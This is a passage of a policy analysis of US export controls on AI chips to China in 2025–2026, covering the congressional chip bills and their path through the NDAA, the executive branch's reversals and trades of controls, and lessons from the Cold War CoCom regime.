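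Floor time is scarce even for bills that nobody opposes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced 19 other measures on the same day as the Chip Security Act, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). They included bills on disaster relief staff, nuclear energy in Europe, and flying the American flag over foreign aid projects. House leaders had to weigh these against measures from every other committee.

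Sponsors therefore try to attach their bills to the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Sponsors of many other bills do the same. The title page and contents of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) list a water projects act and a forestry act.

Attaching a bill to the NDAA also protects it from a veto, because a president who dislikes one provision must reject the whole defence bill to block it. President Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him.

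But before NDAA negotiators include a provision, they by custom ask for approval from the chairman of the committee that would normally handle it. For export controls, that is the Senate Banking Committee. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to the three chip bills, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed.

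The NDAA can also be delayed by disputes unrelated to chips. In mid-July 2026 the three bills were in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that Senate leaders had agreed to add to the Senate version. Senate Democrats then blocked debate on the whole NDAA because they opposed the war in Iran and the bill's cost.

The House passed its own version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that could not pass the Senate. Trump had announced he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that bill.

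The defence bill, the only one likely to carry the chip measures into law, was then stuck until after the November elections. In September, Democrats who supported the chip measures held a news conference to demand votes on them during the Chinese president's visit to Washington. They could blame Republicans for the lack of separate votes, but they had helped cause the delay by opposing the defence bill.

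### Opposing a president of one's own party

The president's position made some Republicans reluctant to criticise chip sales openly. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* describes growing private unease among Republicans who publicly accepted Trump's decision to allow H200 exports. One person who had talked to Republican lawmakers had heard no support for the policy among those in the House. Such anonymous remarks don't establish how widespread the unease was, but later events in the committee are consistent with them.

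Republicans who wanted tighter controls avoided presenting their bills as criticism of Trump, so a Republican could support them without saying that the president was wrong. Mast described AI OVERWATCH as continuing the president's own limits on the most advanced chips, and told colleagues he had drawn on "technical assistance" from the administration. Bill Huizenga, the sponsor of the Chip Security Act, presented it as carrying out recommendations in Trump's AI Action Plan. Jefferson Shreve, who had not spoken out against the sales, introduced a bill to let BIS hire 25 technical experts.

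Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote "Correct" when sharing a post that accused the AI OVERWATCH Act of handicapping the president. Most Republicans on the committee voted for the bill anyway. A bill can get through committee despite a presidential adviser's opposition, but it also needs floor time from party leaders, who want many other things from the president.

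Democrats faced no such conflict and had something to gain by attacking Trump. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused him in September of having "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that the same Democrats had done nothing while President Biden let critical technologies go abroad. Attacks like Schumer's draw attention to the bills but make it harder for a Republican to support one without seeming to side with the Democrats.

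### What the 42 members agreed on

Another vote in the same January meeting shows how limited the agreement was. Gabe Amo, a Democrat, proposed adding a nonbinding statement that selling H200s to China endangered national security. The committee rejected it along party lines, then approved the bill almost unanimously.

Members who want to be tough on China disagree about which chips to deny it:

- Chris McGuire, the former official whose production estimates appeared earlier, would ban exports of all AI chips to China.
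- Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, would ban the H200 and everything better.
- Mast's bill would ban chips above the level of the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and make the administration notify Congress before it licenses the rest.
- The administration licenses the H200 case by case and has not committed itself to a permanent limit.

AI OVERWATCH attracted people with different views because it postponed the dispute over the H200. Meeks told colleagues that he wished the bill banned the chip, but he valued the delay and the chance for Congress to review each sale. A Republican could vote for it and still maintain that Trump had made the right decision. The 42 votes therefore show wide support for denying Blackwell chips and giving Congress a role, but not necessarily for reversing the policy that had prompted the bill.

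Agreement between the parties weakens when someone has to write the details of a bill. A sponsor who adds an H200 ban to satisfy Democrats will lose Republican support, and one who drops the review of weaker chips will lose Democratic support. Each change also gives lobbyists another chance to persuade someone that the bill has gone too far.

### Control hawks and those who would run faster

These disagreements are much older than AI chips. In *Trading with the enemy*, Meijer (2016) traced how the United States had made export policy towards China since 1979, using 199 interviews, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables. He describes a struggle between coalitions that formed in the 1990s. The "control hawks" wanted to keep broad restrictions on technology with military uses. The "Run Faster" coalition thought the United States would stay ahead by innovating faster than its rivals,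 funded partly by exports.

Both coalitions were arguing about security. After the Cold War, many items important to armed forces came from commercial industries, and China could buy them from several countries. Meijer concluded that the United States could no longer contain China technologically as it had contained the Soviet Union. If so, strict controls would cost American companies sales without keeping the technology from China's army. Meijer found that a growing group in Washington therefore wanted simpler controls to preserve the industries on which American military strength depends.

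His account explains why the dispute over chips doesn't follow party lines. The hawks include Mast and Jim Banks, the Republican who led the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate, as well as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. Jensen Huang's case for selling to China is much the same as the Run Faster coalition's. The 2018 law on export controls satisfied both groups by listing military superiority and commercial competitiveness as goals without ranking them.

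Meijer's account fits AI chips less well in three respects. First, the coalition Meijer describes wanted to loosen controls that no longer worked because the technology was widely available. By contrast, American companies and manufacturers in allied countries dominated the market for AI chips when Washington restricted them in 2022. Anyone who thinks China would be short of chips without American supplies therefore has less reason to accept the Run Faster argument for AI chips than for the goods of the 1990s.

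The industry is also more divided. Chipmakers want Chinese customers, who compete with companies that train AI models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Finally, the Trump administration's policy matches neither coalition. Sacks wants to keep Chinese AI dependent on American chips, and Trump has treated chip limits as something to adjust in trade policy. An official who sees a control as something to negotiate with will resist any law that fixes it in place, whether strict or lenient. That helps explain why the White House fought both AI OVERWATCH, which would have banned some chips, and the GAIN AI Act, which would not have banned any.

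### The objections on the merits

Some objections deserve consideration regardless of any financial interest behind them. Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted "present" in January, told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator". He worried that a congressional review at the end of the licensing process would delay production, and suggested moving it to the beginning. That would reduce uncertainty for companies, but Congress would then judge a sale before the departments had studied it.

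Congress already reviews foreign arms sales in much the same way, and it has never blocked one by passing a resolution of disapproval, despite about 300 attempts over some 50 years by Khawam's count. The president can veto a resolution, so blocking a sale that the president wants takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The review has had more effect through informal talks, because the State Department usually waits if a senior committee member objects. But the department can go ahead anyway, as it did in February 2025 with $8 billion of arms for Israel. An administration that resents the chip law would have little reason to wait when a member objects.

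Banning the best chips outright avoids this weakness, but Khawam warns that a ban in law can outlast the reasons for it, because Congress finds it as hard to repeal a control as to pass one. For example, Congress imposed satellite controls through the NDAA for fiscal 1999, and presidents could not lift them until another NDAA allowed it more than 13 years later. Khawam would prefer a review without a ban. Supporters of a ban answer that a review would be too easy for this president to overcome.

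Some critics also argued that the bill intrudes on the president's control of foreign affairs. This objection is weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president's authority over dual-use exports comes from laws that Congress passed.

In a letter on 3 September 2026, industry groups asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the NDAA, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led the effort. The groups argued that even an impression of greater government control over American technology would make foreign customers stop trusting it.

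China's 2025 allegations about security flaws in the H20 chip are an example of that distrust. Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases, but a law requiring tracking would make such accusations easier to believe. Buyers in friendly countries may have the same worry and fewer other reasons to raise it. How much this worry matters depends on what the tracking reveals and to whom.

The letter also opposed the MATCH Act. That bill would have the Commerce and State departments negotiate with the countries that supply chipmaking machines, and extend American controls to those countries' companies if the talks failed. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes some of the most important machines. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese government had already complained in July, when senators moved to put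 the measures in the NDAA.

Anthropic did not join the lobbying against the bills, according to an Axios report that Roll Call cites, so the letter did not represent every large AI company. But Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so its dissent is not independent evidence that the bills are wise. The letter isn't independent evidence either, because Nvidia has a financial interest. Its warning about customers' trust may still be true, but the groups would have made a stronger case by showing how many customers had left or threatened to.

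### What the final text kept

Senators and negotiators changed the bills considerably before they entered the final NDAA. The fullest account of the chip provisions is a Korean newspaper report, 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The table compares that account with Mast's June draft for the House NDAA, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Mast's terms on these points matched those his committee had approved in January.

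| Issue | Mast's text, June 2026 | Final NDAA text, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips for Chinese companies | BIS must refuse every licence | BIS must refuse every licence |
| When BIS may first change the performance limits | 24 months after the administration gives Congress an AI strategy | After 18 months |
| Notice to Congress before BIS licenses weaker chips | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 15 days |
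| Quantity of weaker chips | No fixed cap, but BIS must certify that the sale won't harm the US lead in computing power | At most half of the supply of the same chip to US customers |

The shorter ban came from the Senate. A news item of 15 July, reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026), reports that the manager's amendment had cut the ban from two years to 18 months.

The six-month difference is a large concession because of its timing. If the period starts when the bill becomes law, and that happens in December 2026, BIS could begin changing the limits in June 2028, when President Trump would have about seven months left in office. A 24-month period starting on the same day would have left him about one month. Under Mast's text, the wait could have been longer still, because the period would not have started until the administration delivered its strategy.

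Shortening the review period from 30 days to 15 would also give Congress only as much time to examine a sale of AI chips to China as it gets for arms sales to NATO members. For arms sales to most other countries, it gets 30 days. Fifteen days is rarely enough for both chambers to pass a resolution, and it leaves committee staff little time to investigate a buyer.

The NDAA's volume cap is stricter than Mast's text in one way, because it sets a number, but BIS had already imposed the same limit in January. Putting that limit into law would stop a later official from quietly removing it, but it would also allow China to buy large numbers of H200s. Mast's text would have cancelled all existing licences for such chips and frozen new ones until two weeks after the administration delivered its strategy.

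That strategy had to address the main disagreement about selling older chips. Mast wanted the administration to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones, and to estimate what Chinese AI could do with only Chinese chips made on Chinese equipment. Officials might well have written the report to suit the president's policy, but they would have had to give reasons that others could check.

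His text was also meant to stop Nvidia from designing new chips to fit just under the limits, as it had with the H20. Any data-centre chip first sold after 1 January 2026 would be banned completely at a TPP of 4,800, well below the limit of 21,000 for older models. Nvidia could have kept selling the H200 with licences, but it could not have developed a slightly better replacement for China.

The provisions on chipmaking machines also changed. The final text names ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and certain machines for joining chips together. But it exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China. This should protect the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, which run large factories there. 부산일보 reports that McGuire told Reuters the equipment rules were weaker than in the original bill.

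The negotiators also added a provision that would benefit American AI developers, including several that had opposed the bills through their trade group. It would require the government to decide within 210 days whether to restrict exports to people who run networks of fake accounts for distillation.

### Did a scandal move the bills?

While Congress was negotiating the final text, lawmakers were investigating Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials allege that she is a Chinese spy, which Jensen Huang disputes. Prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, and the company has denied wrongdoing. Jensen Huang resigned in November, returned within two weeks and testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

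The Business Times reports that criticism of Huang from both parties "propelled lawmakers to back the package". The executive branch also reacted, with BIS's November rule on remote access to chips, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as the first policy response to the scandal.

The order of events suggests that the hearing did not rescue the bills. All three were in the Senate's manager's amendment by July, four months before the scandal. Scott approved them before he opened the hearing, so what Huang told senators that day cannot explain his decision. Final negotiations on the NDAA also usually end in December, regardless of the news.

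The scandal could still have influenced Scott, who decided after weeks of damaging reports. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to remove a chip provision at the same stage. A year later, removing one would have looked like a favour to a company under investigation. It is unclear whether Scott would have agreed without that pressure.

A few earlier cases suggest that a scandal can help export controls become law despite the president's opposition, by making them risky to remove. Congress passed the 2018 export control law without a scandal, but the Trump administration supported it. The satellite controls of the 1990s passed after the Hughes and Loral affair, although President Clinton opposed the transfer to the State Department. The ZTE provision and the GAIN AI Act both had majorities in the Senate, but the White House opposed them and negotiators dropped them.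 A scandal may not be enough, since ZTE had admitted breaking American sanctions before the penalties against it were dropped.

Congress had bills ready when the scandal came because supporters had worked on them for years. The committees had voted, the sponsors had found allies in both chambers, and the bills were already in a Senate package. The scandal did not produce a tougher law, either. The final text kept the 18-month ban that senators had accepted in July and still let China buy the H200.

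## Why does the executive branch reverse its own controls?

Congress wrote the 18-month ban in the defence bill to bind the president as well as to restrict China. Since January 2025 the executive branch has dropped one major control four months after publishing it, suspended another after six weeks, and twice licensed sales to China of Nvidia chips that it had blocked. The reasons it gave mostly concerned trade, diplomacy and the market for American chips, which are also a president's responsibility, and had little to do with new findings about military risk.

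### What a president weighs

An official who reviews a licence application asks what harm the item could do. A president must also ask what the control will cost elsewhere. Roughly, a president gains from keeping a control if

S > C + (p × R) + F

Here *S* is the security benefit, and *C* is the commercial and diplomatic harm, including the loss of customers who switch to foreign technology. *p* is the chance that the other country retaliates, and *R* is the damage if it does. *F* is any payment the government would receive for allowing the sale. Nobody has reliable numbers for these terms, but the formula shows how a president can abandon a control without changing his mind about the danger, because a foreign government can raise *R* or a company can agree to pay *F* while *S* stays the same.

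Timing also matters, because the security benefit of a control builds up over years, while a car plant that closes for lack of parts makes the news within days.

Company heads can influence a president's estimates directly. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, report that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang largely convinced Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips was good for American security. Officials who disagree don't usually get to make their case to the president one-on-one. But this access doesn't always favour sales. When Trump was deciding in November 2026 whether to act against suspected chip smuggling, he called Elon Musk, who supported the restrictions.

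### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. It wanted to stop China from getting chips through other countries, and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule put countries into three tiers:

- **Close allies.** The United States and 18 partners, including Japan and Britain, could buy chips with few limits.
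- **Most other countries.** India, Israel, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and many more each had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards it.
- **Arms-embargoed countries.** China and the others in this group still faced a presumption of denial.

Companies that met security standards could exceed the allowance. An American cloud company with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in top-tier countries, including the United States. It could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed AI models.

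Nvidia called the rule misguided. Microsoft, which builds data centres around the world, argued that middle-tier countries would doubt their supply of American chips and turn to China. The European Commission objected that only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, even though the EU is a single market. Supporters, including Anthropic, thought the limits would make smuggling harder and give other countries a reason to secure their data centres properly.

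On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That day Trump began a tour of the Gulf in Saudi Arabia. Reuters reported that week that the United States had a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times the rule's basic allowance for the whole period to 2027. The new administration dropped the rule without facing any retaliation over it, because it cared more about foreign customers than the old one had.

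BIS promised a replacement but left the abandoned rule in the regulations for 18 months. Parts of it had restated older guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied. The November 2026 rule on remote access removed most of the abandoned rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

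The November rule also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. All five had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, so the administration restored part of what it had dropped, though for far fewer countries and without national allowances. This suggests that the Diffusion Rule was too broad, as its critics said, but that its supporters were right about the risk of diversion through third countries.

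### The affiliates rule and China's rare earths

Before September 2025, the Entity List generally covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS closed this gap on 30 September with the affiliates rule, which automatically applied the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies (BIS, Federal Register, 2025).

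On 9 October China announced new controls on rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets and other components. It added five metals to the seven it had controlled since April. It also required foreign companies to get Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

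China's commerce ministry complained that Washington had issued a string of restrictions, including the affiliates rule, after trade talks in September. But China had probably spent more than ten days preparing such detailed controls, so the American rule may have prompted China to issue them but not to draft them.

China's threat worked because the country refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of rare-earth magnets. The metals earn China very little compared with its other exports, but a shortage of these cheap magnets can stop a carmaker from finishing its cars. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025, after China's first round of controls, because it was short of magnets. New refineries take years to build, so buyers have few alternatives during a negotiation that lasts weeks. Chip controls put pressure on China much more slowly because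 it can keep using the chips it already has.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. The two governments agreed to suspend their new measures for a year. China's October controls and the affiliates rule were on hold by 10 November, but China kept its April controls in place.

Under BIS's suspension, the affiliates rule was to return automatically on 10 November 2026. BIS said it would use the year to continue evaluating the security interests involved. On 9 November, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, reports nothing from the evaluation and does not mention China.

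China extended its own suspension to the same date on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The date came from the trade talks. Earlier meetings between the two presidents had extended their truce until 10 January, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The exchange was formally even, since each side suspended a measure it had introduced only weeks before, but its practical effects are harder to compare. During the suspension, unlisted subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies can legally buy many American goods, which BIS can't take back afterwards. American manufacturers can use the same period to stockpile magnets, which reduces China's leverage over them. However, China's April licensing system limits how quickly they can stockpile.

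### Trading a security rule

Trump's officials had linked a chip control to rare earths even before the affiliates rule. In July 2025 Lutnick told reporters that renewed sales of the H20 were part of the deal that had restored supplies of Chinese magnets.

Such a trade can be good for security. Missiles and fighter aircraft also need rare-earth magnets, so a president who refuses to bargain may protect a technological lead but hurt the country's weapons production. A temporary deal also gives the United States time to find other supplies. In July 2025 the Pentagon invested in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price so that it could build a large magnet factory.

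But trading away a control gives the other country a reason to retaliate again with controls of its own. China got the affiliates rule suspended in return for suspending its strongest measure. On 16 October 2026, it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. Until China issues a final list, exporters must register in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

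These AI controls would give China less leverage than rare earths do. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so foreigners would keep the models they have downloaded. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. China may want some of these restrictions for its own security regardless of US policy, but once they are in force, its negotiators can offer to suspend them.

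American officials are similarly tempted to create controls to trade away later. Companies then have to guess whether a new rule will last. If they expect a deal, they have less reason to redesign products or look for other customers, and Chinese buyers have good reason to wait.

Fear of retaliation can also stop officials from introducing a control at all. Caputo and Curi report that Lutnick warned colleagues on 5 November 2026 that action against companies suspected of diverting chips would "start a trade war with China". His colleagues replied that China was already doing what he feared.

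BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Five days later, China extended its suspension of another set of controls, on gallium, germanium and other materials for chips and weapons, until 27 January 2027. It kept its ban on sales to American military users, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. So the rule did not immediately set off a trade war, though both governments had good reason to keep the truce until their next meeting, which they expect to hold at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

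It is less clear what the United States has gained from the truce beyond renewed supplies. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November, and analysts told AsiaOne that Trump had gained little from the meetings (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). The Shenzhen summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes (*Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

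### The government's share of chip sales

In August 2025 Trump announced that the government would receive 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China. Nvidia told investors that month that officials had said they expected the payment but had published no regulation requiring it. The company's general counsel, Tim Teter, later told lawmakers he had informed the administration that Nvidia would not pay, because he saw no legal basis for it, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). Nvidia had reported only about $50 million of licensed H20 sales by November 2025, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

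Trump set a higher rate for the more powerful H200. Huang told House investigators that Trump opened at 50%, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25% (Geddry, 2026, *The Sticker Price of National Security*).

This time the administration collects the money as an import duty when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. Representative Gregory Meeks, a critic of the sales, says the administration devised this method after Teter warned that a direct payment would have no legal basis (The Intellectualist, 2026: *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*).

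Both arrangements face two legal objections. The first is the constitutional rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour tax on exports because the government had based it on the value of the cargo rather than the services exporters used. A charge based on a percentage of chip revenue has the same weakness. The second is that ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Meeks argues that the administration was trying to do something illegal, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*.

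The import duty is easier to defend than the 15% payment. Trump imposed it under a 1962 law that lets presidents restrict imports on national security grounds, and customs collects it when the chips enter the country. But the government exempted chips for American data centres, so the duty falls largely on chips that will be re-exported. A court might therefore rule that it is an export tax. Nvidia is the most obvious company to sue, but it has little reason to because the arrangement lets it sell its chips.

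At the price of $25,000 per chip assumed earlier, a 25% duty on all 879,868 approved chips would raise about $5.5 billion, only around a tenth of one percent of what the federal government collects in a year. The money matters more politically, because a president can present the sale as a good deal for taxpayers. The government also earns nothing from refusing a licence, however much harm the refusal prevents.

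In theory, a charge could make the parties to a sale pay for some of the risk they impose on others. If Nvidia added the full 25% to its price, a Chinese company with a fixed budget could buy 20% fewer chips. If Nvidia absorbed the charge, the company could buy as many chips as before, and Nvidia would lose part of the income that supporters of sales want it to spend on research. But Trump and Huang reached the rate by haggling, and no one has published an estimate of the military risk it is supposed to cover. A charge also doesn't reduce the danger from a chip that reaches a Chinese military laboratory.

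### Commerce and its rivals

The departments involved in these decisions have disagreed publicly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television in November 2026 that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Huang scandal, on the Entity List. He added, "But Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

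The Entity List committee can add a company by majority vote. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, so the supporters Bessent named may have had enough votes. But BIS chairs the committee and writes and publishes the rules that carry out its decisions. If Commerce's leaders don't want a listing, they can leave the rule unwritten or unpublished until someone senior enough objects.

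Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed sources, report that this happened repeatedly. They say Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November 2026, while Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, resisted. After the November decision, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

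BIS seems to have moved faster on sales. Kessler pressed staff to approve Nvidia H200 chips for China faster, three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

BIS announced that Treasury and the National Security Council had written its remote-access rule. This was another sign of the rivalry, since agencies don't usually say that someone else wrote their rules. Commerce may have wanted to avoid responsibility, or its rivals may have wanted credit, but either way the announcement shows that the White House had gone around the department with the legal authority.

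These accounts may be too hard on Lutnick. Bessent spoke the day after Huang resigned, when everyone involved had a reason to blame someone else. He also said Trump had made it clear that China should not get Nvidia chips above the H100, as Catalini and Rugaber (2026) report in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*. Yet Trump had personally approved sales of the H200, a better chip. One official told Axios that Lutnick had earlier met Trump privately to change his mind, so the president's indecision may have caused some of the delay. Trump could have ordered Commerce to act months before the scandal became public.

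### Flexibility and the earlier record

The administration argues that its system is rigorous. It has both tightened and loosened controls, and it points to the sharp fall in licences for Entity List companies since Biden left office. It also says it wants other countries to build their AI on American technology, which they are unlikely to do if they think Washington will ration it. And officials need to be able to change a rule quickly when it turns out to be too broad, or when a foreign government threatens factories and weapons production.

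Earlier administrations also made exceptions and bargained with controls, including Trump's first.

| Date | President | Control relaxed | What the government cited or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Trump | Ban on sales to ZTE | A $1 billion fine and new management |
| October 2022 and October 2023 | Biden | Limits on equipment for foreign-owned chip factories in China | Protection for allied companies |
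| November 2023 | Biden | Entity List entry for a Chinese police forensic institute | Chinese cooperation against fentanyl |
| May 2025 | Trump | AI Diffusion Rule | Better relations and foreign sales |
| July 2025 | Trump | H20 licence refusals | Chinese magnets |
| November 2025 | Trump | Affiliates rule | Suspension of China's October controls |
| December 2025 | Trump | Presumption of denial for the H200 | A 25% duty |

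Biden came closest to the later deals when he delisted the forensic institute to get Chinese help with an unrelated problem. The first Trump administration had listed the institute over abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities. The concession covered only a single police laboratory, though, and Biden's officials said publicly that they would not negotiate over chip controls.

The Biden administration also kept its controls when China retaliated. In December 2024, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. But the administration had only seven weeks left in office, and the ban did not threaten to close car plants. It is unclear whether the administration would have kept its controls if faced with China's rare-earth controls of October 2025.

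Biden's officials were flexible mostly through individual licences, which let trade with listed companies continue without a public reversal but made the concessions harder for outsiders to see. Trump has made larger concessions more openly, although the official notices often omit the reasons. BIS could make a more convincing case that it needs flexibility by explaining each change when it makes it. For the affiliates rule, it would have to say what it learned about the subsidiaries during the year it set aside to study them, and why the risk was acceptable until January.

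## Why can one country not deny a technology alone?

The United States can deny China only the technologies that no other country will sell it, even if the president never bargains away a control. This problem is called foreign availability. A control works only if every capable supplier joins, and each supplier has a reason to stay out. The other suppliers of chipmaking machines are mostly Dutch and Japanese, so American policy depends partly on what those countries' governments decide.

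### The supplier's dilemma

Suppose the United States and an ally make equally good versions of a machine that China wants. Sales to China would earn a total profit of 8, which the two would split if both sold. Keeping the machine out of China is worth 6 to each of them, but they get that benefit only if both refuse to sell, because either one can supply the whole market.

| | Ally refuses | Ally sells |
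|---|---|---|
| US refuses | US 6, ally 6 | US 0, ally 8 |
| US sells | US 8, ally 0 | US 4, ally 4 |

Two countries that could each sell a technology face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by selling, whatever the other does. Selling brings a payoff of 8 instead of 6 if the other refuses, and 4 instead of 0 if the other sells. So both sell and get 4, although each would get 6 if both refused.

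Suppose the United States fears China more than its ally does, so that denial is worth 12 to it. The United States will refuse to sell as long as the ally does, but the ally will still sell because its own payoffs haven't changed. The United States can offer the ally a side payment to refuse. If the payment is worth 3, the ally gets 9, more than the 8 from selling. The United States keeps 9, more than the 4 it would get if both sold. The payment could be a subsidy, better access to the American market or military help.

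The United States can also threaten to penalize the ally for selling. A penalty of 3 would cut the ally's gain from selling alone to 5, less than the 6 it gets by refusing. Threats are tempting because the United States doesn't have to carry out one that works. But the ally may not believe the threat if carrying it out would also hurt American companies or a military alliance.

Allies deal with one another for decades, which makes cooperation easier than in the table. A government that sells now may lose its allies' favours later if they find out. The table also applies only where either country's machine will do. A chip factory needs machines for every step, so a country that is the only source of one of them can hold up the factory on its own.

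### How CoCom worked

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including most of NATO and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their restrictions on trade.

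Delegates met in Paris and kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any one member could block another's sale of a listed item or stop the rest from adding an item to a list. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

A member could ask for an exception if it could show that an item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use. There were thousands of exceptions each year during the détente of the 1970s, and the United States asked for many of them. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their missiles. As the United States requested more exceptions, so did the other members.

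In the best-known breach, in the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the electronics that guided them. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to detect.

Toshiba at first turned the Soviets down. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French companies were already selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of the rules. By refusing, Toshiba had been in the top right corner of the table, giving up profit without denying the Soviets anything. The French government later argued that its companies' machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

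Soviet submarines had already begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so the sale, worth about $17 million, was probably not the only cause. Congress still punished the sale in 1988 by banning imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and barring its parent company from US government contracts.

### Three lessons for controls on China

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom, all of them discouraging for the present controls.

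Export control lists grow, and longer lists are harder to enforce. In the late 1970s the Pentagon shifted its focus from products to the know-how behind them and listed fifteen broad areas of technology, much like the fourteen fields that BIS named in 2018. In the 1980s it insisted on controlling personal computers that, as The Economist noted, anyone could buy "at a thousand different places". Each addition gives officials more applications to read and allied companies another reason to cheat. Lind and Mastanduno see the same growth in the chip controls, which the Biden administration presented as a high fence around a "small yard" and then widened in 2023 and 2024. A former Biden official told them he had fought every day to keep the yard small.

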